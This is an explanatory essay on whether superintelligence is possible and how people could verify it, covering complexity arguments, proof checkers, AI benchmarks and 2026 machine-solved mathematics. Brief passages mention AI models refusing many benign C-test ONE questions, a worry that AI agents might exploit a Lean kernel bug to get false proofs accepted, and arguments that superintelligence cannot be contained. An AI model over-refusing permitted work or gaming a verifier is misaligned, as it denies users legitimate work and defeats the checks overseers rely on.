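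The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. The margin $\varepsilon(n)$ can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$. With $n=1{,}000$ and $d=2$, the margin can be one in a million. If every situation calls for a yes or a no, and people always give the same answer in a given situation, the program then needs to be right only 50.0001 percent of the time. Ingenia's method doesn't have to succeed every time, either.

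According to the Ingenia theorem, this problem is intractable if a slightly stronger version of the conjecture that P is not NP is true. In that case, the work needed to solve it grows explosively as situations become more complex, whatever method is used.

The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives samples that each pair a string of bits with a single bit, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts the single bit perfectly, or no short program predicts it noticeably better than guessing. The solver must determine which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already proved that this problem is intractable.

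If Ingenia had a fast learning method, the solver could feed it the puzzle's samples as if they were human behaviour, test the resulting program on new samples, and repeat this several times. The solver could then conclude that a perfect predictor exists if the best program beat chance, and that none exists otherwise. This would solve an intractable puzzle quickly, so there can be no such method.

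Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that only looks human-like, and that its errors can't be kept small. They assume that human thought is a form of computation, so they accept that a program with human abilities exists, but they claim that nobody can find it in practice.

The problem is that the symbol $\mathcal D$ changes meaning, as *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out. It stands for human behaviour when van Rooij and colleagues introduce the task, but in the proof it stands for any distribution that a fast program can sample from. A method might learn human behaviour easily but fail on the samples in the puzzle, in which case it wouldn't help solve the puzzle. The proof shows only that no fast method can learn from every such distribution, which computer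 scientists have known since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy shows that the same proof would also imply that some tasks machines can already learn are intractable. Every step still holds if human behaviour is replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, yet neural networks learned to classify those photographs well in 2012. The proof would even imply that learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones is intractable.

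Van Rooij and colleagues mention that people with pen and paper can in principle compute anything a computer can, so perhaps some human behaviour is as hard to learn as the worst case. Guerzhoy doubts that people carry out arbitrary algorithms. If they use only known ones, the training data might include those algorithms, or the intermediate steps that people write down. Nobody could learn to predict messages that someone encrypts with a secret key, but other people can't predict them either. A few unlearnable situations also wouldn't be enough to support the theorem, because a learner can fail in many situations and still meet its low standard of beating chance overall.

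Every learning method also has built-in assumptions that suit some problems better than others. Image classifiers worked partly because their design suited natural images. Children learn human behaviour from a limited number of examples, using brains that evolved for the task. A real impossibility proof would have to show that engineers can't find suitable assumptions for a machine. Guerzhoy acknowledges that nobody might ever find them.

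Another problem is that the theorem is about imitating people, and a system doesn't have to behave like a person to outperform one. AlphaZero became better than any person at chess without studying human games. Even a valid proof that machines can't learn to be human-like would not rule out a machine that did medicine, law and engineering differently from people and better.

### Are people already universal?

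David Deutsch argues in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be explained. If so, no mind could have ideas permanently beyond human understanding, and a machine could be better than a person only in speed and memory, which people can increase with computers.

The idea resembles the universality of computers. Yampolskiy says the Church-Turing thesis makes human intelligence equivalent to a universal Turing machine, if the human has unlimited resources. But the thesis is only about carrying out procedures, which doesn't require understanding, as with Stockfish's code. Deutsch himself distinguishes understanding from following instructions. He thinks people understand things by guessing at explanations and criticising them, and that this ability has no built-in limit. That may be true, but no theorem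 about explanation supports his claim in the way Turing's work supports the universality of computers.

Speed and memory also matter. Suppose an AI system performs a trillion arithmetic operations for each word it writes. A person doing one operation a second would need about 32,000 years to work out a single word. In practice, no one could understand an explanation that took that long to follow. Deutsch's view therefore allows a speed superintelligence, and it doesn't clearly rule out Bostrom's quality form, which only has to do work that people can't do in practice.

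In December 2025 Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly about whether human intelligence is general. LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said there is no such thing as general intelligence. He thinks people are highly specialised and seem general to themselves only because they can't imagine the problems they can't solve. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that, under the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some extent. But he said that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, and can in theory learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data.

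LeCun answered that they disagreed mostly about words. He granted that a trained person with endless pens and paper could compute anything, but said people would be hopelessly inefficient at most problems. He supported this with a calculation about sight. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible signals, and $2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$ ways to sort them into two groups. A brain with $10^{14}$ connections, each storing 32 bits, has at most $2^{3.2\times10^{15}}$ configurations, so it can represent only a vanishingly small fraction of those ways.

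The calculation is right, but it has the same weakness as the no-free-lunch average. Almost all of the missing ways of sorting are random lists that nobody would want to use, so the calculation doesn't show that people are bad at anything useful. LeCun's broader point, that human brains suit the problems our ancestors faced, is more a reason to expect that other minds could do better than to think they couldn't.

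Hassabis's point doesn't show that intelligence stops at the human level either, because a system that can eventually learn anything may still learn very slowly. A student who needs ten years to learn medicine and a machine that needs a week could both be general in his sense.

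## How could people confirm that a system is smarter than they are?

If superintelligence is possible, somebody may one day announce that they have built it, and other people will have to judge whether the system is smarter than they are. These judges won't know all the right answers in advance, or they would be as clever as the system. But they often don't need to, just as someone who could never run 100 metres in ten seconds can still time a runner who does.

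### Answers that are hard to find and easy to check

Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes less than a minute with a pencil.

The gap between the work of factoring a number and the work of checking the answer grows quickly with the size of the number. In 2020 a team factored RSA-250, a 250-digit challenge number. According to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020), this took 2,700 years of processor time, spread across tens of thousands of machines. Each factor has 125 digits, so checking the result by hand takes 125 × 125 = 15,625 single-digit multiplications and many additions. A person could do this in a few days, and a laptop could do it in a tiny fraction of a second.

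In November 2026 a rumour spread that an AI laboratory had broken RSA-2048, the encryption that protects much of the web. Breaking it means factoring 617-digit numbers. No laboratory had publicly claimed to have done this, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* explains that the paper behind the excitement didn't concern RSA. A laboratory that could break RSA-2048 could easily prove it by publishing the factors of a 617-digit number. Somebody else would have to choose the number, since anyone can multiply two large primes and then pretend to have factored the result.

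Correct factors don't show how someone found them. Eric Lu of Cognition factored the 260-digit RSA-260 in September 2026 using about 4,900 days of graphics-processor time, worth around $414,000. AI agents helped write and tune the code, but Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* stresses that the underlying method was already established. The record reflects good engineering and a large budget more than a new idea about numbers.

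Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, or even that P does not equal NP. If P equals NP, a machine could solve famous puzzles with one general method and no particular insight into any of them, though much would depend on how efficient the method was. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) makes this point about encryption. Finding such a method would be a remarkable achievement, but using it to solve more puzzles would not be.

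A hash can help when the answer is a prediction. To show later that they knew something today, a person can publish its hash now and reveal the text afterwards. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi did this with the title of the unpublished encryption paper, though less than an hour later somebody else posted a title with the same hash. An AI system could use the same method to prove that it made a forecast before the event, as long as it didn't also publish hashes of every other possible forecast.

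### Asking random questions

Some claims have no short answer to check. If a machine reports that a puzzle has exactly three billion solutions, it can list them, but the list doesn't show that there are no others. An interactive proof lets someone with limited time test such a claim by asking the machine random questions.

People can become almost certain that someone else has an ability they lack. Suppose a man can't tell two brands of cola apart, but his friend claims she can. He tosses a coin to decide which brand to pour, keeps the bottle hidden, and asks her to name it. If she were only guessing, she would get 20 answers right in a row about once in a million attempts.

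The sum-check protocol does something similar for calculations. Take the rule "$x$ or $y$", where 1 means true and 0 means false. The formula

$$g(x,y)=x+y-xy$$

equals 1 when the rule holds and 0 when it doesn't. Adding up its values for all four combinations of 0 and 1 therefore counts the solutions, and there are three. Now suppose a machine falsely claims that there are four.

1. The checker asks for the total over both values of $y$, with $x$ left as a letter. The honest answer is $g(x,0)+g(x,1)=x+1$. Its values at $x=0$ and $x=1$ are 1 and 2, which add up to 3. To defend its claim, the machine has to send something else, such as $2x+1$, whose values add up to 4.
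2. The checker picks a random number from 0 to 100 for $x$, say 37. The machine's formula gives 75, so the machine must now defend the claim that $g(37,0)+g(37,1)=75$. The true total is 38.
3. The checker asks for $g(37,y)$, with $y$ left as a letter. The honest answer is $37-36y$. The machine needs a formula whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 75, so it sends $37+y$.
4. The checker picks a random $y$, say 12. The machine's formula gives 49, but the checker works out directly that $g(37,12)=37+12-444=-395$, and rejects the claim.

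The checker accepts only straight-line formulas, because the correct formulas are straight lines. Two different lines cross at most once, so a false line gives the right value for at most one of the 101 numbers. The machine gets two chances at such a match, so a false claim survives with a probability of at most 2/101, or about 2 percent. If the checker runs the whole test three times with new random numbers, the probability falls below 1 in 100,000. Being clever doesn't help the machine, because it has to send each formula before it learns the next random number.

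With only four combinations, the checker could have tried them all. With 100 letters there are $2^{100}$ combinations, or about $10^{30}$, but the protocol needs only 100 rounds and one direct calculation at the end. Suppose no letter appears to a higher power than the tenth, and the checker picks from a trillion numbers. The checker then accepts a false claim with a probability of at most $100\times10/10^{12}$, or one in a billion.

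In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, proved how far this kind of questioning can go. IP stands for the problems whose answers a checker can verify through random questions in a reasonable time. PSPACE stands for the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. ("Reasonable" means that the amount grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.) Shamir's theorem is

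$$\text{IP}=\text{PSPACE},$$

so the two sets contain exactly the same problems. They include the question of who wins with perfect play in many board games, on boards of any size, as long as the games can't go on too long. A poor player could therefore question a perfect one and become almost certain that a position is winning, without understanding why.

The theorem allows the machine unlimited computing power, though. A real machine might find the right answer by a shortcut but be unable to answer the checker's questions. The claim must also be stated in exact mathematical form, and nobody knows how to do that for a claim such as whether a peace treaty will hold.

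### What a proof checker leaves for people to check

Mathematicians have long had trouble checking each other's work. The Indian Express article *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes how Thomas Hales submitted a proof about the densest way to pack spheres. The proof combined hundreds of pages of argument with huge computer calculations. After years of review, the journal's referees could not certify all of it, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

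Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft in 2013, is now the best-known program for checking proofs by computer. It treats a proof as a kind of program. For example, a proof that $n$ is even can consist of a number $k$ and a check that $n=2k$. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one writes a procedure that takes their halves, $j$ and $k$, and returns $j+k$ with a proof that $2j+2k=2(j+k)$.

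A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks that every step of a proof follows from fixed logical rules. The check is the same whether a professor or an AI system wrote the proof. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs.

This makes it possible to check proofs that no person could read. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis has about 17 million lines of Lean code. Reading one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take 16 years. The organisation that develops Lean ran the checker and announced its "full confidence" in the proof a day after the result came out, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

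The kernel could have a bug, and a reader of Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) worries that a swarm of AI agents might find it and use it to get a false proof accepted. The worry is sensible for any system that makes millions of attempts to satisfy a checker. The main protection is that programmers have written the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in every version.

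A more likely problem is that the formal statement doesn't mean what people think it means. In Lean's arithmetic for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0, because there are no negative numbers. A theorem that uses subtraction carelessly can be true in Lean only because of this rule. If an extra assumption contradicts the others, Lean will accept a proof of anything. So people still have to read the statement of the theorem, the definitions behind it and any added assumptions. These are usually much shorter than the proof.

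In 2026, a team led by Anders Hansen found that the Lean code for OpenAI's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, didn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports OpenAI's explanation that its models may have produced two different proofs. In another dispute that year, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that a different machine-checked result from OpenAI establishes only a weak kind of existence, which the official description of the problem explicitly excludes. A proof checker's kernel can't settle that dispute, because it can't check whether the theorem proved is the one people wanted.

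### Chess ratings above the human range

Contests demand even less of the judge. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can see who won, without understanding a single good move.

Chess ratings turn results into a scale. A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point. If one player's rating is $D$ points higher than the other's, the expected score per game is

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}.$$

A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. When players do better than the formula predicts, their ratings go up.

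The scale can continue past the best human because machines can play each other. Suppose the world champion has a rating of 2,850 and a program scores 76 percent against the champion. The program's rating is then about 3,050. A second program that scores 76 percent against the first gets about 3,250, and a third that scores 76 percent against the second gets about 3,450. The formula predicts that the champion would score only 3 percent against the third program, even if they never meet.

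Magnus Carlsen's highest chess rating was 2,882, and the best chess programs have ratings of around 3,600. If the two rating scales matched, Carlsen could expect about one draw in 32 games against them. The scales may not match, because the programs' ratings come almost entirely from games between programs, but nobody doubts that the programs are stronger.

A high rating can hide a weakness that the usual opponents never exploit. In 2023 an amateur Go player beat one of the strongest Go programs in 14 games out of 15, using a trick that another computer program had discovered. The losing program was still far better than any person at ordinary Go. A test of whether a machine is better than people should therefore let people look for its weaknesses, not just count its wins against other machines.

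### SuperARC

Ratings depend on the opponents, and most exams depend on what their human authors can solve. Two tests from 2026 are designed to avoid both problems by measuring difficulty with information theory.

Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, in *SuperARC*, start from the idea that understanding something means being able to compress it. The main test, which appeared in the journal Nature Communications, gives a model 100 short sequences of zeros and ones and asks for a formula that reproduces each one. Take 0101010101. "Repeat 01 five times" captures the pattern. "Put a 1 in positions 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10" is also correct but mostly lists the data, and "print 0101010101" just copies it. The score is

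$$\varphi=\delta_1\rho_1+\frac{\delta_2\rho_2}{10}+\frac{\delta_3\rho_3}{100},$$

where $\rho_1$ is the share of answers that are correct and neither list nor copy, $\rho_2$ is the share that correctly list positions and $\rho_3$ is the share that correctly copy. Each $\delta$ is a number from 0 to 1 that rewards compression.

The best language model, ChatGPT-4.5, scored 0.042 out of 1. It got every sequence right, but only by listing positions. ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 were among the newest models in the study, though they are now old. They got every formula wrong and scored 0. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that models can get worse at basic reasoning while they improve on tests designed around people.

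That conclusion is doubtful. Models that copied every sequence scored about 0.007, which ranked them above models that got every formula wrong. The models with wrong formulas may have been trying to find a real pattern. A short string of bits often has no description shorter than itself, in which case copying it is the best possible answer. The models did much better on sequences of ordinary whole numbers, but Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues attributed this to memory and left those sequences out of the main ranking.

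The researchers' own method, which searches a large collection of small programs, got the top score of 1. They describe this result as "by design", since the same method supplies the standard for judging the answers. AIXI comes first on the Legg-Hutter score for much the same reason.

The test also uses an unusual definition of superintelligence. Hector Zenil, who led the work, says in *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (Nautilus, 2026) that a superintelligent system would have to be both superhuman and flawless at abstraction and prediction. A machine could be far better than every person at nearly everything and still fall short of that standard.

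### C-test ONE

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) criticises SuperARC for relying on a fixed stock of mostly binary sequences, treating shared human knowledge as contamination, and failing to rule out rival answers. For example, the letters a, b, b, c, c are followed by c if the rule is "write the $n$th letter $n$ times", but by d if the rule is "write a once and every other letter twice". Both rules are about equally simple, so the question has no clear right answer.

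His own test, C-test ONE, measures difficulty with Levin complexity, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

$$Kt(x)=\min_p\{\ell(p)+\log_2\tau(p)\}.$$

Here $p$ is a program that produces $x$, $\ell(p)$ is its length in bits and $\tau(p)$ is the number of steps it takes. The sum reflects how long it takes to find $p$ by search. Someone who runs all programs side by side, giving more time to the shorter ones, will find $p$ within about $2^{\ell(p)}\times\tau(p)$ steps, a number whose base-2 logarithm is $\ell(p)+\log_2\tau(p)$. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps has a total of about 30 bits, so the search takes about a billion steps, and each further bit doubles that number. A computer can calculate Levin complexity, at least in principle, but not Kolmogorov complexity.

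In C-test ONE, the programs are English descriptions that a small language model carries out. A description takes fewer bits if the model gives it a high probability after reading the sequence. One of Hernández-Orallo's example sequences begins with Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Montenegro, and the rule is to follow the Mediterranean coast from country to country.

A weak examiner can set questions that a much stronger mind can't answer. For example, the examiner can use a rule to produce a sequence, then ask for the rule. Recovering the rule is much harder than producing the sequence, just as factoring the product of two primes is harder than multiplying them.

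Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash invented rules for 151 items, and three filters then removed the bad ones:

- 107 items had a rule that gave consistent results when the model ran it several times.
- 71 of these showed enough of the sequence to exclude every equally simple rival that the search had found.
- 51 of these passed a final check, in which the main reference model, Qwen3-14B, continued the sequence correctly with the help of a hint.

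Twelve models then took the test. For each sequence, they had to get all of the next five terms right. For the 51 certified items, the rank correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79, where −1 would mean that a harder item always had a lower success rate. The models' overall results also correlated fairly well (0.76) with a general index of AI capability from the research group Epoch AI.

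GPT-5.6 Sol did best. On a smooth curve drawn through its results, its success rate drops below two-thirds at 129 bits and below one-third at 190 bits. The hardest item is at 380 bits, so better models have room to score higher.

However, that region contains few items, and its size depends on the reference model. With Phi-4 in place of Qwen3-14B, it runs only from 178 to 187 bits. The running time also adds very little to the prediction, since the description's length in bits alone has a correlation of −0.78 with success. The figures in bits are upper limits on difficulty, because a shorter hint may exist that nobody has found. Still, it is impressive that a method that uses so little compute let a small model predict fairly well which questions much stronger models would get wrong.

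Neither test has a human baseline. SuperARC's ranking contains only machines. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which people produced random-looking sequences, but they say more work is needed on how well people predict, and they don't expect people to do well. Hernández-Orallo did no experiments with people, and he uses "supra-intelligence" for the region beyond the model under test, not beyond human ability. Until people take these tests, the results can rank machines but can't show that a machine is smarter than a person.

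### Could people read the program instead?

If people could work out a program's abilities from its code, they wouldn't need tests. Rice's theorem, which came up in Schlereth's argument, rules out a general procedure for this, at least for abilities that depend only on what the program outputs for each input.

No procedure can tell, for every program, whether it plays perfect tic-tac-toe. For any program $P$, we can write a program $Q$ that first runs $P$ to the end and then plays perfect tic-tac-toe. $Q$ plays perfectly if $P$ stops, but never makes a move if $P$ runs forever. A procedure that could tell whether $Q$ plays perfectly would therefore also tell whether $P$ stops, and Turing proved that no procedure can do that for every program. The same argument applies to playing chess, diagnosing diseases or any other ability.

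In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) use related ideas to argue that nobody could guarantee control of a superintelligence, because that would require simulating every possible kind of program. In a later version of the argument, they also conclude that no procedure can decide whether a machine is intelligent.

Fox thinks this conclusion is wrong because intelligence also depends on how a program gets its answers, especially how long it takes. If ChatGPT had taken a year to reply to each question, people would have found it much less intelligent, even if its answers had been the same. For any program, there is another that gives the same outputs more slowly. If the fast one counts as intelligent and a slow enough one doesn't, intelligence is not a property of inputs and outputs alone, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it.

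A time limit helps in the tic-tac-toe example. If the program has to make each move within a million steps, a tester can run it for a million steps in every possible position and see what it does. But a time limit doesn't always help, because no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its running time stays below the square of the input's length for all of the infinitely many possible inputs. Fox therefore argues only that nobody has proved intelligence undecidable, and that nobody can until someone defines intelligence more exactly.

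Rice's theorem also allows people to understand particular programs, and programmers do so every day. Today's AI systems are harder to understand because their abilities depend on billions of numbers that nobody set by hand. People usually find out what such a system can do by running it, but this can underestimate its abilities. A correct answer to a new, hard question shows that the system can answer it, while a failure may have a cause other than inability. Three of Anthropic's models refused so many of the questions in C-test ONE that Hernández-Orallo had to use versions that fell back on another model.

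### Work with no quick check

Much intellectual work can't be checked as easily as a factorization, which people can confirm by multiplying the primes. If a machine proposes a school reform, people may need 20 years to see how the pupils turn out, and they will then disagree about how much the reform affected the outcome. A drug is easier to judge because doctors can give it to half the patients in a trial and compare the results, but the trial still takes years.

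Even in mathematics, the proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof is correct but not that it is valuable. The Indian Express quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who argued in an October 2026 lecture that solving problems is only a means to broader ends.

People could ask the machine to explain its reasons, which often makes an answer easier to judge. But a machine that argues well can be convincing when it is wrong. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems changed people's minds more than elite debaters did. Judges are safer when they can check something other than the argument, such as the number of patients who recovered.

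Breadth is harder still to establish, because testers can try only some of the tasks that matter. If they drew tasks at random from a complete list, ordinary statistics would help. Suppose a machine beats the best people on all 300 tasks in a random sample. If it were really worse on 1 percent or more of the full list, the probability of such a clean record would be at most

$$0.99^{300}\approx0.05.$$

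But nobody has a complete list of cognitive tasks, and real tests are not random samples. Researchers choose tasks that are easy to run and mark, such as mathematics and programming, and AI developers can train their systems on those same tasks. Three hundred victories in mathematics would be very little evidence of how well a system would run a school.

DeepMind's threshold is also hard to test because it requires a large group of experts to compare the system with. Paying 20,000 experts $100,000 a year each would cost $20 billion over the ten years and provide a comparison for only one task. The only affordable substitute is a problem that a whole field has tried and failed to solve, preferably one whose solution is easy to check, and mathematics has hundreds of these.

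## Have existing AI systems already proved it?

AI systems solved dozens of open problems in mathematics in 2026, including the most famous one. Machines had already been beating people at narrower tasks for decades.

### Chess, Go and proteins

The chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997, and AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. In a 2020 contest, AlphaFold predicted protein shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Its predictions were often about as accurate as the measurements, and no person can do that by thinking about a protein's chemical formula.

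One counterexample is enough to refute a general law. Deep Blue refutes the claim that no machine can outperform the best human at anything that takes thought. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, refutes the claim that machines can only imitate good human play. It learned without any human games and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

Someone could put Stockfish, AlphaGo and AlphaFold behind a menu and call the package a single system, but it would be superhuman at only three tasks. A package with a superhuman program for every task would meet most definitions of superintelligence. But a lot of work consists of finding out what the task is. For example, a doctor whose patient complains of tiredness doesn't know at first whether the cause is a blood disorder or an unhappy marriage.

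### The mathematics of 2026

In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. In July Anthropic's model Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra. In September OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem after its model worked on it for 88 hours.

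On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers reporting solutions or progress on 372 open problems, roughly 9 percent of the 4,000 or so it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6 percent of the problems tried. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which is a normal amount of repair for research mathematics.

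*New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the model mostly worked from a single prompt, which told it to produce a full solution even if the problem was open. Each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this cost $100 to $1,000 per result, so all 372 results would have cost about $37,000 to $372,000, not counting failed attempts.

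Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples. A machine can sometimes find a counterexample by searching through many candidates, whereas a general proof usually has to cover infinitely many cases.

The most surprising October result was about prime numbers. Write $\pi(x)$ for the number of primes up to $x$ and $\mathrm{Li}(x)$ for a standard estimate of it. The error in the estimate depends on where a certain function, the Riemann zeta function, equals zero. Its important zeros are complex numbers whose real part lies between 0 and 1. If none of them has a real part above $\theta$, then, ignoring factors that grow slowly,

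$$|\pi(x)-\mathrm{Li}(x)|\lesssim x^{\theta}.$$

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all these zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. Before October, nobody had proved the bound for any $\theta$ below 1. OpenAI's model proved it for 7/8. There are about $1.8\times10^{22}$ primes below $10^{24}$, and a $\theta$ of 7/8 allows an error of around $10^{21}$, or 5 percent. A $\theta$ of 1/2 would allow an error of around $10^{12}$, or one part in 18 billion.

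The mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the full hypothesis six weeks later. He released the proof as Lean code on 20 November. Experts had already vetted the statement he proved, which was in Lean's standard library. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that his theorem matches the library's statement exactly, which rules out the usual worry that a machine has proved the wrong thing.

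On 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic independently published proofs of Valiant's conjecture, a 47-year-old problem about the limits of efficient calculation. OpenAI released nine more papers the next day, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). One improves the fast Fourier transform, which phones and medical scanners use to split a signal into frequencies. For $n$ data points, the standard method takes about $n\log n$ steps. An October result had already reduced this to $n(\log n)^{0.9999999999999}$, though in *The Mathocalypse* Aaronson (2026) doesn't expect anyone to use that method soon. The November method takes about $n\sqrt{\log n}$ steps. For a million data points, it reduces the factor of $\log_2 n$ from about 20 to about 4.5, while the October method reduces it by less than one part in a hundred billion. The formula leaves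 out constants that could still make the new method slower on a real computer.

Counts of solved problems can mislead. Left to Solve, a website that a student built in three nights, reported 2,616 solutions within days of its launch. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* explains that many of the problems come from an encyclopedia of number sequences, and that some proofs answer questions that were mistranslated into Lean.

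A better measure uses problems that mathematicians have shown they care about. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. That annual rate is 16 times that of the best earlier year, when four were resolved. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

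### What did people contribute?

Alpöge had wanted to prove the Riemann hypothesis since childhood, and he steered the work. The proof builds on one that Sergei Stepanov found in 1969 for a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. There, the task comes down to limiting how many solutions an equation can have. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that equals zero at every solution, several times over. A polynomial of degree $D$ has at most $D$ zeros, counting repeats. If it has $m$ repeats at each of $N$ solutions, then

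$$N\le\frac{D}{m}.$$

So if a polynomial of degree 1,000 has 20 repeats at every solution, there are at most 50 solutions. Checking for repeats takes calculus, which doesn't work on whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how Alpöge found a substitute in a chain of mathematical transformations, each replacing one repeat. Claude worked out that a sum over the numbers up to $X$ needs a chain of $\sqrt X$ transformations, so 1,000 for the numbers up to a million.

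Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and he doesn't yet understand all of the proof. He hasn't published his prompts or said how much computing he used, so outsiders can't divide the credit exactly. But Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* makes clear that Claude didn't work alone. In an earlier attempt that Anthropic described, Claude failed to settle the hypothesis but proved a different result. The later success may have needed Alpöge's guidance, a better model, or OpenAI's October results, where his timeline starts.

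The Riemann proof shows that a very good mathematician with Claude can do what no mathematician had managed without it. It is weaker evidence of what Claude can do alone.

The evidence from other results is stronger. For most of the October problems, people chose the problem, wrote a standard prompt and waited. Anthropic's paper on Valiant's conjecture names an internal Claude model as its author. The conjecture compares two calculations on a square table of numbers. For the table with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, they are

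$$ad-bc\qquad\text{and}\qquad ad+bc.$$

Larger tables work the same way, and NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that a 13-by-13 table has more than six billion terms. Mathematicians know a shortcut for the version with minus signs. Claude proved that the version with only plus signs has no comparable shortcut, at least for methods that use just addition and multiplication. OpenAI's system also proved the conjecture, so the result didn't depend on one gifted collaborator.

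The computer scientist Amnon Shashua says in Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* that no human mathematician would have thought of Claude's tools for this problem. He compares Claude to AlphaGo Zero, whose moves puzzled experts. Nobody can know what people would have thought of in another 50 years, but a specialist's astonishment is some evidence that the machine did more than speed up familiar work.

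All these systems learned from mathematics that people had written, but so did every mathematician.

### Why the earlier failures matter less than they seem to

AI solved 234 of OpenAI's 4,000 open problems. Comparing this with humanity's score of zero is misleading, because an open problem is by definition one that people haven't solved.

Suppose two equally good students take the same exam. Each has a 90 percent chance of answering any question correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. The first student gets ten questions out of 100 wrong. The second will get about nine of those ten right, and anyone who saw only those ten questions would think the second student was far better.

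Unsolved problems in mathematics are like the exam questions that humanity got wrong. The bias is smaller here than in the exam, because thousands of people had many years to try the famous problems, so bad luck is unlikely to explain their failure. Comparing speeds also avoids most of the bias, because people and machines faced much the same list of well-known problems. More of those problems were solved in six months than in the previous 34 years.

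OpenAI's model didn't solve the other 91 percent of the problems, but people hadn't either, so these failures don't show that it is worse than people. But Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that OpenAI hasn't said which problems these were. If the failures were concentrated in certain fields, human specialists might still be better in those fields.

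Solving problems is also only part of a mathematician's work. After the Navier-Stokes announcement, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published an open letter warning that using open problems to test AI models could close off lines of research without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have since signed it. The November results partly address the concern about techniques, since many of them share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are higher-dimensional tables of numbers. Nobody has yet measured whether machines are better than people at choosing worthwhile questions.

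Hardly anyone expected the Riemann proof so soon. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, reports that about five weeks earlier Terence Tao had suggested it might take until 2050. A week before the proof, forecasters still expected it around 2035. Claude, when asked about a 40-day period, put the chance at 0.05 percent. These forecasts are a reason to be wary of confident claims about what AI can't do soon.

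### Has superintelligence arrived?

On 22 November Elon Musk wrote that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", according to Mint. He did not define the term. Earlier in the year, the scientist Gary Marcus had complained in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* that none of the executives making similar announcements had defined their terms.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made a more careful argument the same day. He thinks the hardest problems in nearly every academic field are easier than the Riemann hypothesis. If AI can solve it, he reasons, a lack of intelligence can't be stopping AI from beating the best people in other fields. Business Today reports that he thinks the remaining obstacles are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", where plumbing presumably means connecting models to the tools and data they need.

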